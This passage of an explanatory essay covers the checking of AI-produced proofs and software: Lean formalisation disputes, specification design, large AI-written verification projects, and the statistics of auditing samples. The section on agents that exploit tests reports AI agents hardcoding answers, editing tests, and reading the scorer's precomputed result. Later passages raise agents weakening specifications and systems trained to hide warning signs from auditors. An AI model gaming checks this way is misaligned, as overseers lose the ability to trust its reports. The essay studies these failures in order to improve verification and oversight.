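- As intended: there is a number c such that, for every packing and every r, the density is at most π/√18 + c/r.

If c = 10 works for all packings, none of them can exceed Kepler's limit by more than a tenth of a percentage point in a ball of radius 10,000. But if c can differ between packings, one might need c = 10 and another c = 10 million, so the theorem no longer gives a single radius that guarantees this margin for all of them. Both versions are well-formed formal statements, so the kernel reported no error.

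The difference hardly matters for the conjecture. For any single packing, c/r shrinks towards zero as the radius grows, whatever c is, so Hales's version still shows that no infinite packing has a density above π/√18. The example is weak evidence that misstated theorems have done damage, but it does show that a difference in meaning can get through a project that Kallel and El Louadi call the most carefully executed of its generation.

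### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

One of OpenAI's ten results led to a dispute that Lean couldn't settle. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, in which any two combine into another and each has a reverse. Mathematicians can use a group to build a larger object called its von Neumann algebra, and different groups often produce the same algebra. In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens to a group that has property (T) and is also ICC, which means that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates (roughly, copies of it seen from other positions in the group). OpenAI's model produced infinitely many counterexamples, different groups that have both properties and share an algebra.

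A day later, J. L. Nielsen published a paper arguing that one of these groups had neither property. According to *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026), Nielsen had gone through all 37,000 lines of code and concluded that the lemmas about ICC were about a transformed version of the group, not the group itself. Nielsen admitted to not checking whether a second group was ICC.

Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean, and that code compiled without errors. So one Lean file apparently proved that the groups had the required properties, and another that they did not. If Lean is consistent, the two files can't be about the same groups and definitions. At least one of them must prove something other than what its author described, and compiling them again would not show which.

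Kallel and El Louadi followed the argument until August 28. By then, a mathematician at OpenAI had rebutted the critique, and commentators had found an apparent mistake in its group theory. Nielsen's institution seemed to exist only as a website, and the text looked machine-written. Some people asked language models who was right. As far as Kallel and El Louadi could tell, no specialist had read the 223-line statement and publicly explained what it meant.

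They contrast this with a result from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues published a short version of the disproof that they had checked themselves, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. There was no dispute over the claim. But with only one result on each side, it is hard to know how much of the difference was due to the human version and how much to the number of people who understand each subject.

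The Connes conjecture is false in any case, because mathematicians now have other counterexamples. Shuoxing Zhou constructed two groups with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, independently of OpenAI, and wrote out a proof in ordinary mathematical prose in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (2026). Zhou checked the material and takes sole responsibility for it. The paper also describes OpenAI's groups as having both properties. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives another counterexample by a different construction. The reference work MathWorld treats OpenAI's groups as valid and as also settling a related question.

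Nielsen's claim that the conjecture remains open is therefore wrong, and the specific objection to OpenAI's groups probably is too. Yet on September 13 a user of the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), was still sharing the critique's abstract. As of early December, Nielsen does not appear to have withdrawn it, and nobody seems to have published a line-by-line reading of OpenAI's formal statement. New proofs answered the mathematical question and made that reading less urgent. Such proofs won't always be available, since a long proof of a general theorem may have no short alternative.

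### Can a computer check what a statement means?

In "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that formal proof can establish relations only between formal objects. A proof can show that a program satisfies a mathematical description, but not that the description fits the physical machine that will run it. Kallel and El Louadi apply the argument to mathematics. A computer could prove that a Lean statement expresses the twin prime conjecture only if it had a second formal version of the conjecture to compare it with. Somebody would then have to decide whether that second version expresses what mathematicians mean, which is the original problem again. They conclude that this series of checks always ends in an unaided human judgement.

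The argument shows that nobody can prove statement fidelity in the way the kernel proves a theorem, but its conclusion about human judgement goes further than that. A language model can compare a Lean statement directly with the original prose, without anyone formalising the prose first. Its verdict is evidence rather than proof, as a mathematician's would be. On Artificial Wasteland's website, AI agents found the thirteen overstated sentences. Fetzer's argument gives no reason to prefer a tired specialist to a model with a good record on such comparisons. People still have one special role, because the question is what they meant, and the model can only infer that from what they wrote.

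To reduce the risk of a mistake in formalising a conjecture, two teams can formalise it separately and have a computer try to prove the two versions equivalent. If it succeeds, any error must be in both. The teams could still misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way, and two copies of one AI model are especially likely to do so.

Authors can also prove test lemmas, which are small facts that should hold if a definition is right. With a local definition of property (T), they could show that some well-known group has the property and that the integers under addition do not. A definition that every group satisfied would fail the second test. Like tests of ordinary software, these lemmas catch gross errors more reliably than subtle ones.

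In translation back into prose, someone who hasn't seen the original conjecture describes in words what the Lean statement means, and a mathematician compares that description with the conjecture. The comparison would expose the false twin prime statement if the translator faithfully wrote "if p is greater than N". An AI translator might well recognise the famous conjecture and write that down instead, so a literal translation is more useful.

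Mistakes in definitions also tend to surface when later proofs use them. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project to formalise a theorem about interactive proofs with quantum provers, in which AI systems had to repair formal statements before the main argument would work. Nothing in the project builds on the final theorem, so no later proof can expose a mistake in its statement, which is why that statement most needs a human reader.

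Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, a problem no computer can solve in general. No method can therefore work for every possible text, but one may still succeed with a particular theorem, just as programmers can often tell that a particular program will stop.

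They also report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. This matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof, since Lean hasn't confirmed its argument. The mismatch doesn't by itself cast doubt on the theorem. If the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts a proof of it, the theorem is true even if the written proof is faulty.

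The most effective remedy may be to settle the meaning of a definition once and then reuse it. Kallel and El Louadi assume that each new claim needs about the same amount of expert reading, but the Riemann hypothesis needed hardly any because experts had already checked the definitions it uses. Kallel and El Louadi also recommend that authors use library definitions wherever these exist. Where new definitions are unavoidable, a person can take responsibility for them. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code, while the author checked the main Lean definitions and statements. The accompanying files list where the formal statements differ from the text.

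All this depends on the quality of the library. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that a hasty effort would probably do lasting damage. Vetting a definition saves work for everyone who uses it later, but if a definition is wrong and people assume somebody has vetted it, the mistake will carry over into all the work that uses it.

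### Proof as a social process

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which others read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it in their own work. The three did not expect people to gain such trust in formal proofs that programs are correct, because those proofs are too long and tedious for anyone to put through this process.

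DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply the argument to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and to proofs in Lean generally. They begin with the difficulty of getting definitions right. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler stated that a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count its corners, edges and faces. For a cube this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took another hundred years to work out which solids the formula applies to. DeMillo and Lipton doubt that an AI system would get such definitions right when writing them formally, and predict that for truly interesting theorems formal provers will always report failure.

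The Riemann hypothesis, which their paper still treats as open, shows that this prediction was wrong. The Euler example is better, but it counts against informal proofs at least as much as formal ones. Euler had no precise definition of a solid, and Lean would have required one before accepting any proof. The definition might have been the wrong one, but readers could at least have seen what it was.

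DeMillo and Lipton also ask who checks the checker. They report that Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture and that nanoda failed to catch it. This is strong evidence against relying on two kernels just because different people wrote them. Con-leche is meant to prevent this kind of failure, since a proof about a program covers bugs that nobody has thought of yet. People must still place some trust in compilers and hardware, but the social process is no more reliable, because readers make mistakes too, and Bainbridge's point about unpractised operators applies to mathematicians who seldom read a full proof.

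Lean has removed doubts that remained after people had read a proof. The mathematician Peter Scholze still had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs, according to slides from Lean (2026). A team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean and found that it needed only minor corrections. The team also simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze described Lean as an assistant in finding a way through the proof's "thick jungle". Here people used a formal proof to improve the original, whereas De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had assumed that a formal proof would be of no use to readers.

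In his essay Proofs and Prompts, Friedman takes a position between the two sides. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every step that isn't compelling. Friedman thinks that Lean automates the sceptic, but that its certificate is a poor substitute for doubts that mathematicians have worked through themselves. His complaint, like DeMillo and Lipton's last and best argument, is more about what people get from knowing the theorem than about whether it is true.

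### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

DeMillo and Lipton ask what use a perfectly correct proof would be if nobody could read it. They compare having such a proof to learning the trillionth digit of π. They argue that mathematicians value a proof for techniques they can apply elsewhere, and that an unreadable proof offers none.

Short proofs can leave people just as puzzled. Anyone can confirm the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with a page of algebra. But Akhil Mathew, who suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that a result like this gives mathematicians the "how" without the "why". They can see that the formula works, but not what led to it or where to look for others.

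But just knowing that a theorem is true can be very useful. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers whose answers are guaranteed to be right only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis holds. Alpöge's release also proves that form for the functions that Miller's test needs, so programmers can now rely on the test without understanding the proof. Many other theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them now hold without that assumption.

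Understanding a proof also helps people verify it. Kallel and El Louadi point out that a referee who works through a proof line by line notices whether the theorem makes sense, because following the argument requires knowing what its terms mean. Once a computer checks the steps, someone has to read the definitions as a separate task. That work is less rewarding than learning a new technique.

Mathematicians disagree about whether to accept a result before anyone can explain it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, an essay from September 2026, argues that they should wait. Levent Doğan, a mathematician in Munich quoted in the essay, wonders why anyone should assume that AI systems will become excellent at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind thinks that people who value mathematical truth for its own sake should welcome it even where they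 can't understand it. Doğan may well be right about explanations, but that is no reason to withhold belief in the meantime. A mathematician can be certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true and still have no idea why, and not knowing why is a good reason to start on the 76,000-line version.

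## How far can people specify what software should do?

Mathematicians had a vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean before anyone had a proof, but programmers seldom have anything comparable. Most software comes with a rough description in ordinary language, some tests, and many unwritten expectations. A computer can check a program against a specification for every possible input, but someone has to write the specification first, which is harder than it looks even for very simple programs.

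### Specifying a sorting function

Suppose a function must sort a list of numbers in ascending order. Its specification has a precondition, which states what must be true of the input, and a postcondition, which states what must then be true of the output. The precondition could be that every entry is an ordinary number. This excludes the special value that many programming languages use for results such as 0/0. That value is neither smaller nor larger than any number, so a list that contains it has no correct order. If the input breaks the precondition, the specification allows the function to do anything.

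A sorting function's specification needs two postconditions. No number in the output may be larger than the one after it, and the output must be a rearrangement of the input, so that every number occurs equally often in both. The first condition is obvious, but a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, because an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order. Also requiring the output to be as long as the input would still allow [0, 0, 0] for the input [3, 1, 2]. Under both postconditions, each list of numbers has exactly one correct output, which for [3, 1, 2] is [1, 2, 3].

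To prove that a program meets its postcondition, programmers usually look for an invariant, a statement that stays true while the program runs. Insertion sort, which many people use to arrange a hand of cards, takes one number at a time and puts it in its place among those already sorted. Its invariant is that after k steps, the first k numbers are in order and are a rearrangement of the first k numbers of the input.

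| Step | List | Part in order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

The invariant holds after step 1, because a single number is always in order. If it holds after any step, inserting the next number in the right place keeps it true. When k reaches the length of the list, the invariant is the same as the postcondition. This argument works for lists of any length.

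The specification still leaves out a lot. A program could meet it by trying every possible arrangement until it found the sorted one, which for 20 numbers could take 77 years at a billion arrangements a second. It could also send a copy of the list to a stranger, which matters if the numbers are salaries. People can add conditions on time, memory and secrecy, but only if they think of them, and secrecy is particularly hard to specify. For example, insertion sort finishes sooner on a list that is nearly in order, so anyone who times it learns something about the salaries without seeing them.

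### Tests and proofs

A test specifies what a program should do with one chosen input, such as turning [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. A program that merely looked up the tested lists in a table would pass. A proof covers every list, including those nobody thought to try.

In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove that Java's standard sorting function was correct. They failed because an invariant the program relied on did not always hold. They then built a list of about 67 million entries that made the function crash. Years of testing and everyday use had not exposed the fault, since hardly anyone sorts a list that long with its entries in an order that triggers the crash.

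A proof depends on its assumptions. In the 1980s the computer scientist Jon Bentley published a method for searching a sorted list, with an argument that it was correct. The method finds the midpoint between two positions in the list by adding them and halving the sum. The argument assumed that the sum of two positive numbers is always positive, as it is in mathematics, but in Java a sum above 2,147,483,647 becomes negative. Joshua Bloch reported in 2006 that Java's own search function had contained this bug for about nine years.

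Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, prefers tests to proofs in one respect, which is that a failed test gives people a bug report they can read and reproduce. A proof supports a claim about all inputs, but a mistake in any of the definitions behind it can invalidate the whole claim. Passed tests don't have the same advantage as failed ones, because the software could still fail on any input that nobody tried.

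### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proving anything about code took too much work for most projects. CompCert is a verified compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann expected AI to change this and wrote that he would much rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it.

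Ten months later, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Writing a specification for each library from scratch would have taken a huge amount of work, so the team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The team turned each test into a statement about every input under 64 megabytes, of which there are more than 10^150,000,000.

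According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that the program exits normally on any such input, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The proofs cover 239 fuzz tests, and the work took a few weeks.

The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). They are written in the language of Rocq, a proof assistant whose kernel checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. During the work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a vulnerability in libexpat, a library for reading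 XML files.

"Does not crash" is a much weaker property than "does what it should". An image library that returned a blank picture for every photograph would satisfy the first, just as a function that always returns an empty list satisfies a careless specification of sorting. The proofs also assume a processor design called RISC-V and a simplified model of Linux. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that the x86 design is harder to model but much more widely used. A compiler produces different instructions for each design, so a proof about the RISC-V version of a library doesn't cover the x86 version. Leip's team has produced a proof for one complete x86 program.

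Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verified parts of the reference software for Signal, an encrypted messaging service. One of the properties it proved is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's keys today still can't read yesterday's messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. At 200 lines an hour, a person could read those 26,000 lines in 130 hours. But the proofs cover only a small test program for one-to-one conversations, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

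### Verified programs that do the wrong thing

In the Signal project, people guided the agent that wrote the specifications. AI systems do much worse when they write the specification, program and proof from a short description without such help. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) built a system that does all three, using Claude Opus 4.7. On a set of 687 programming problems, with ten attempts at each, it produced 1,545 fully verified programs, of which 229 (15%) failed hidden tests. On a second set of problems, 11% of the verified programs failed. Inadequate specifications are one possible cause, but errors in the tests or in translating the programs could also explain some failures.

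Vempaty and colleagues took the 1,316 verified programs that passed the tests and checked their specifications against examples of right and wrong outputs. Only 535 passed all the checks, or 7.8% of the 6,870 attempts. The system had often written a correct program but proved it against a specification that didn't capture the task. Earlier published scores on the same problems were 5.5% for GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for Opus 4.7 alone, though the procedures differed. Newer models have since replaced both and may well score higher.

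A program can also be "verified" without any proof that its output is correct. Vempaty and colleagues recreated an earlier method and ran it on 164 simple Python problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so there was no requirement on the output to prove. The verifier had confirmed more basic properties, such as that each program eventually stops. Most of the programs were fine, and 93% of attempts passed the ordinary tests, but the verification result didn't show this.

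A precondition can be wrong as well. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a model had to specify a function that takes a list and a number k. The model required k to be smaller than the number of distinct entries in the list, but k may also equal that number. A program could therefore meet the specification and still fail on a valid input.

Experts make similar mistakes, and systems they have verified still contain bugs. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for keeping data consistent across several computers, and found 16 bugs in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues published the results of testing C compilers with random programs. After about six years of computing time, they had found errors in the unverified parts of CompCert, a partly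 verified compiler, but none in the verified part. Both studies suggest that verification worked well where people had applied it.

Hardware can fail in ways that a proof about software doesn't cover. seL4 is the core of an operating system, and its code has been proved to meet its specification. In 2018 researchers revealed that many processors leak secrets when they predict which instructions will come next and run them early. The seL4 proof was still valid, but it assumed an idealised processor and didn't cover this behaviour, so the developers had to deal with the leaks separately.

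### Agents that exploit tests

When developers reward an AI agent for passing tests, the agent can cheat. If the tests for a sorting function use three fixed lists, it can store the three answers instead of writing code that sorts. It might also edit the tests, or make the testing program stop early and report success.

Training is especially likely to reinforce cheating on hard tasks. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of its attempts and cheating always works. On a task it can solve honestly half the time, about 2% of the rewarded attempts are cheats. If it can solve the task honestly only 1% of the time, about half of them are cheats, and if the task is impossible, all of them are.

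Measured rates of cheating vary widely with the task. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see how they were scored. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a faster program but instead found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned it.

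Later that year Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini released ImpossibleBench, which changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. No program can satisfy both, so an agent that passes must have violated the instructions. In one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. An agent has less reason to cheat on ordinary work when it can succeed honestly. These rates are also more than a year old and come from models that OpenAI has replaced, so they are better evidence of how the task affects cheating than of how often current agents cheat.

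Replacing tests with proofs would rule out some of these tricks. An agent can't prove that a function sorts every list if the function works on only three. But an agent that also writes the specification can make it easy to satisfy. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer isn't negative, a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes. Chaudhuri and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring their proving agents to satisfy a specification that has already been approved, which the agents can't weaken to make the proof easier.

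### Should people check specifications instead of code?

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) argues that people should check the question and leave the answer to the verifier, as they later did with the Riemann hypothesis. Miranda admits that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, but thinks checking a translation is far easier than checking a proof.

In the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, makes a similar case for software. Programmers can use Lean to write code, state the properties it should have, and prove that it has them.

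How much work people save by checking a specification instead of code depends on how long the specification is compared with the code. The code is the right comparison, rather than the 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal, because without a proof a reviewer would have read the code. For sorting, a reviewer can check two short conditions instead of a long and intricate program. A specification for payroll software would have to include every tax band, allowance and exception, and could end up about as long as the program. Miranda's proposal works best where a short statement captures most of what people want, as it often does in cryptography, and may save very little work for ordinary office software.

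Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that specifications are now the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but they don't oversell what AI can do with it. They discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to ask Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise some of the company's software, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but say this kind of exercise doesn't show that the remaining code is correct.

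Keles wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". When verification took years, researchers' reputations depended on choosing worthwhile properties, and others reviewed the work and built on it. Even then, the systems had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software tenfold and the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. If that is even roughly right, the volume problem returns, because there are now more specifications than experts can read.

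Keles also doubts that every program has a specification. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define what an engine should do, but no formula describes a good seat. The comparison limits Miranda's proposal without refuting it. A hospital could usefully prove that its booking page never shows one patient's records to another, but it would still have to ask patients whether they could use the page.

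### Guaranteed safe AI

Miranda is more optimistic, and suspects that most of what people care about can be expressed mathematically, love included. A related hope lies behind *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper in which David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed to extend formal guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
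- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right

For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to food and insulin. The specification might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar on any day stays below one in a million. Proving this about a large neural network could be very hard. Engineers might instead put a small verified program between the network and the pump to block any dose that could be unsafe, so that nobody would have to understand how the network chooses its doses.

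The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If the patient goes for a run and the model ignores exercise, the pump could meet its specification in the model while the patient collapses. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that people should not expect strong guarantees about AI threats in the physical world any time soon, partly because nobody can model that world in enough detail. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for uncertain models and guarantees of different strengths, which is a sensible reply for a pump but less reassuring for a system that could affect almost anything.

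Even a perfect world model would not determine which effects count as harm. A vaccination hurts a child without harming them, while a friendly message can harm someone by persuading them to give up a treatment they need. Still, in 2022 Joseph Halpern, a co-author of the 2024 paper, proposed a formal definition of harm with Sander Beckers and Hana Chockler. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

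Somebody still has to choose the default. Suppose a doctor prescribes a cheap drug that helps a little, when an expensive one would have cured the patient. The doctor did harm if the default is the best available treatment, but not if it is no treatment. A verifier could work with either default but couldn't determine which to use. Doctors largely agree on when blood sugar is too low, so a guarantee for the pump might be worth having. They agree much less on which patients should get the expensive drug, so half of them could reject a guarantee for an AI system that helped to decide this, even if the proof was flawless.

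## What can people learn by auditing a sample?

A hospital that can't specify everything it wants from a roster can still ask an experienced nurse to check a sample of rosters. The nurse's findings are evidence about the rosters nobody checked. This kind of audit works well for common faults but badly for rare ones, and simple arithmetic shows where it stops working.

### How many checks it takes to find a fault

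Let p be the share of outputs that are faulty, and suppose an auditor picks outputs at random and notices every fault. Each check then has a probability of 1 − p of turning up nothing. If the checks are independent, all n of them turn up nothing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to a desired chance C and solving for n gives

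n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For a 90% chance of finding a fault that affects 5% of outputs, the auditor needs 45 checks, since n = ln 0.1 / ln 0.95 ≈ 44.9. Reviewers miss some faults, though. If their detection rate is d, each check exposes a fault with probability p·d, which replaces p in the formula. At d = 0.6, the auditor needs 76 checks.

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Checks for a 90% chance, every fault noticed | Checks for a 90% chance, 60% noticed |
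|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 15 |
| 5% | 45 | 76 |
| 1% | 230 | 383 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 3,837 |
| One in a million | 2.3 million | 3.8 million |

The formula doesn't include the total number of outputs, so an auditor needs 45 checks whether the AI system has produced a thousand outputs or a million. But the auditor learns only that faults exist. If 5% of a million outputs are faulty, 45 checks will typically find two or three of the 50,000 faults, and the rest will remain until somebody traces the cause.

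### What a clean sample rules out

If the auditor finds nothing, the same formula gives an upper limit on the fault rate. At a fault rate of p, a sample of n outputs would be clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the auditor rules out any rate at which this probability is below 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean checks, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the outputs are faulty. If the auditor notices only 60% of faults (d = 0.6), the limit rises to 3/(n·d), or 1.7%. Medical researchers use the same rule for drug trials in which no patient came to harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied.

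Ruling out a one-in-a-million fault takes about three million checks in a row that find no fault. At an hour each, that is 1,500 years of full-time work for one person, even if they never miss anything. Yet a system that handles a billion requests a day would produce such a fault about a thousand times a day.

Automatic scoring allows much larger samples, but they are still too small to rule out the rarest harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the limits of tests in which developers send a model harmful requests and count the harmful answers. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 requests. A model that gave harmful answers 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of passing them all, so passing is good evidence that a model's rate is below 1%. But a model with a rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of passing. To have less than a 5% chance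 of passing a model that gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 requests, a developer would need 299,572 independent trials, about three times what Kaur considers feasible.

A sample can support the claim that fewer than 1% of rosters break the rest rule, but not the claim that an AI system will never help anyone build a weapon.

A behavior can easily seem absent when there are too few trials to observe it. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how AI models respond when tools fail at random. Its three lowest failure rates ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. No tool failed in any of the 90 sets of trials at those rates, because each set had at most 50 trials. On a graph, the models would have seemed to stop responding to failures, even though there were none to respond to.

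The sample also has to resemble real use. Kaur compared the wording of two test sets with 9,089 real user requests and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real requests. Auditors who find no harm on such prompts can't infer a limit on the rate of harm in ordinary use unless they have some other reason to think the test represents ordinary use.

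Auditors may also have missed whole kinds of fault. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next check will reveal a new kind, which he credited partly to Alan Turing. The chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of checks. If auditors find nine kinds of fault in 500 test sessions, four of them only once, the chance is about 4/500, or 0.8%.

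Developers tend to check such figures during testing and stop when the results look good, which makes them more likely to stop during a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the probability of a new kind of fault. The limit stays valid however often developers check, provided that the test tasks are independent and come from the same mix as real use, or differ from it in a known way. It does not cover how much damage such a fault would do.

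### Choosing what to check

Auditors can find more faults in the same time by checking more of the outputs that are likely to be faulty. With 200 random checks, the imaginary team that receives 1,000 outputs a week catches an average of 2.4 of the 20 faulty ones. Suppose 100 of the outputs carry a warning sign, such as a note from the AI system marking the output as uncertain, and 11% of these are faulty, compared with 1% of the other 900. If the team checks all 100 marked outputs and a random 100 of the others, it opens an average of 12 faulty outputs and, at the same 60% detection rate, catches 7.2 of them.

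To estimate the overall fault rate, the team has to weight each group's fault rate by that group's share of all outputs, because 6% of the outputs it opened were faulty, three times the true share. It should also keep checking some unmarked outputs at random so that it can tell if the warning sign stops working. High stakes can also justify extra checks. If a fault in an intensive-care roster does ten times as much harm as one elsewhere, checking that roster is worth the time even if faults there are several times rarer.

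How much a warning sign helps varies from one AI system to another. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated how confident it was, and the least confident answers would go to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. But to qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. These review rates depend on how well clinicians are assumed to handle the difficult cases, so the method also calculates the weakest reviewer performance at which a system would still qualify.

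Selection also has to be unpredictable. If a team knows that auditors read the first roster of every month, it can take special care with that one. Auditors can draw the sample after the work is finished, as the checker in Freivalds' algorithm draws its random list after it receives the answer. Warning signs are harder to keep secret, and if developers train a system to avoid them, its work may still contain faults but no longer show the signs.

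### Planting known errors

Managers can estimate what share of errors reviewers catch, which an audit alone can't show, by slipping known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewers report. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, although with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Planted errors also give reviewers something to find when real faults are rare, which may help them stay alert.

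The main weakness of planting errors is that somebody has to think of them first. The faults that survive training on human approval may be ones nobody would think of, and reviewers probably catch fewer of those than of the planted errors.

For safety tests, Kaur recommends a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability, so that testers can measure how often they get the model to show it. Kaur says developers routinely build such models, but almost none publish the result. Testers also need to know how often they would flag a safe model, since a test that flags safe and unsafe models equally often is useless.

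In one of Kaur's invented examples, skilled testers would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. If they try and fail, the odds that the model is unsafe drop to a ninth of what they were. Suppose instead that testers used a fixed list of prompts, and that an unsafe model gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one once in 2,000. It would then take about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much. For rare catastrophes, a deliberate search can therefore be far more efficient than a random sample, but only if the testers are as skilled as the example assumes.

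### One fault in forty rosters

If one program builds the rosters for forty wards, all the rosters share its faults. Suppose the program ignores the extra hour on the night the clocks go back. An auditor who checks 45 rosters in September will find nothing wrong, and would find nothing wrong even if she checked 4,500. On one night in October, the rosters for all forty wards will be wrong. A random sample is a fair guide to September's rosters, but not to how the program handles conditions that haven't arisen yet.

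Shared faults also weaken a single audit when its checks come in groups of similar cases. If each group has m cases whose results have a correlation of ρ, then n checks are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, 45 checks are worth about 24, and the chance of finding a fault that affects 5% of outputs falls from 90% to about 70%. At a correlation of 1, each group counts as a single check. For this reason Chatrath and colleagues don't count repeated runs on the same case as new cases. Developers who combine several safety tests of one model have a related problem, because the tests may share a blind spot.

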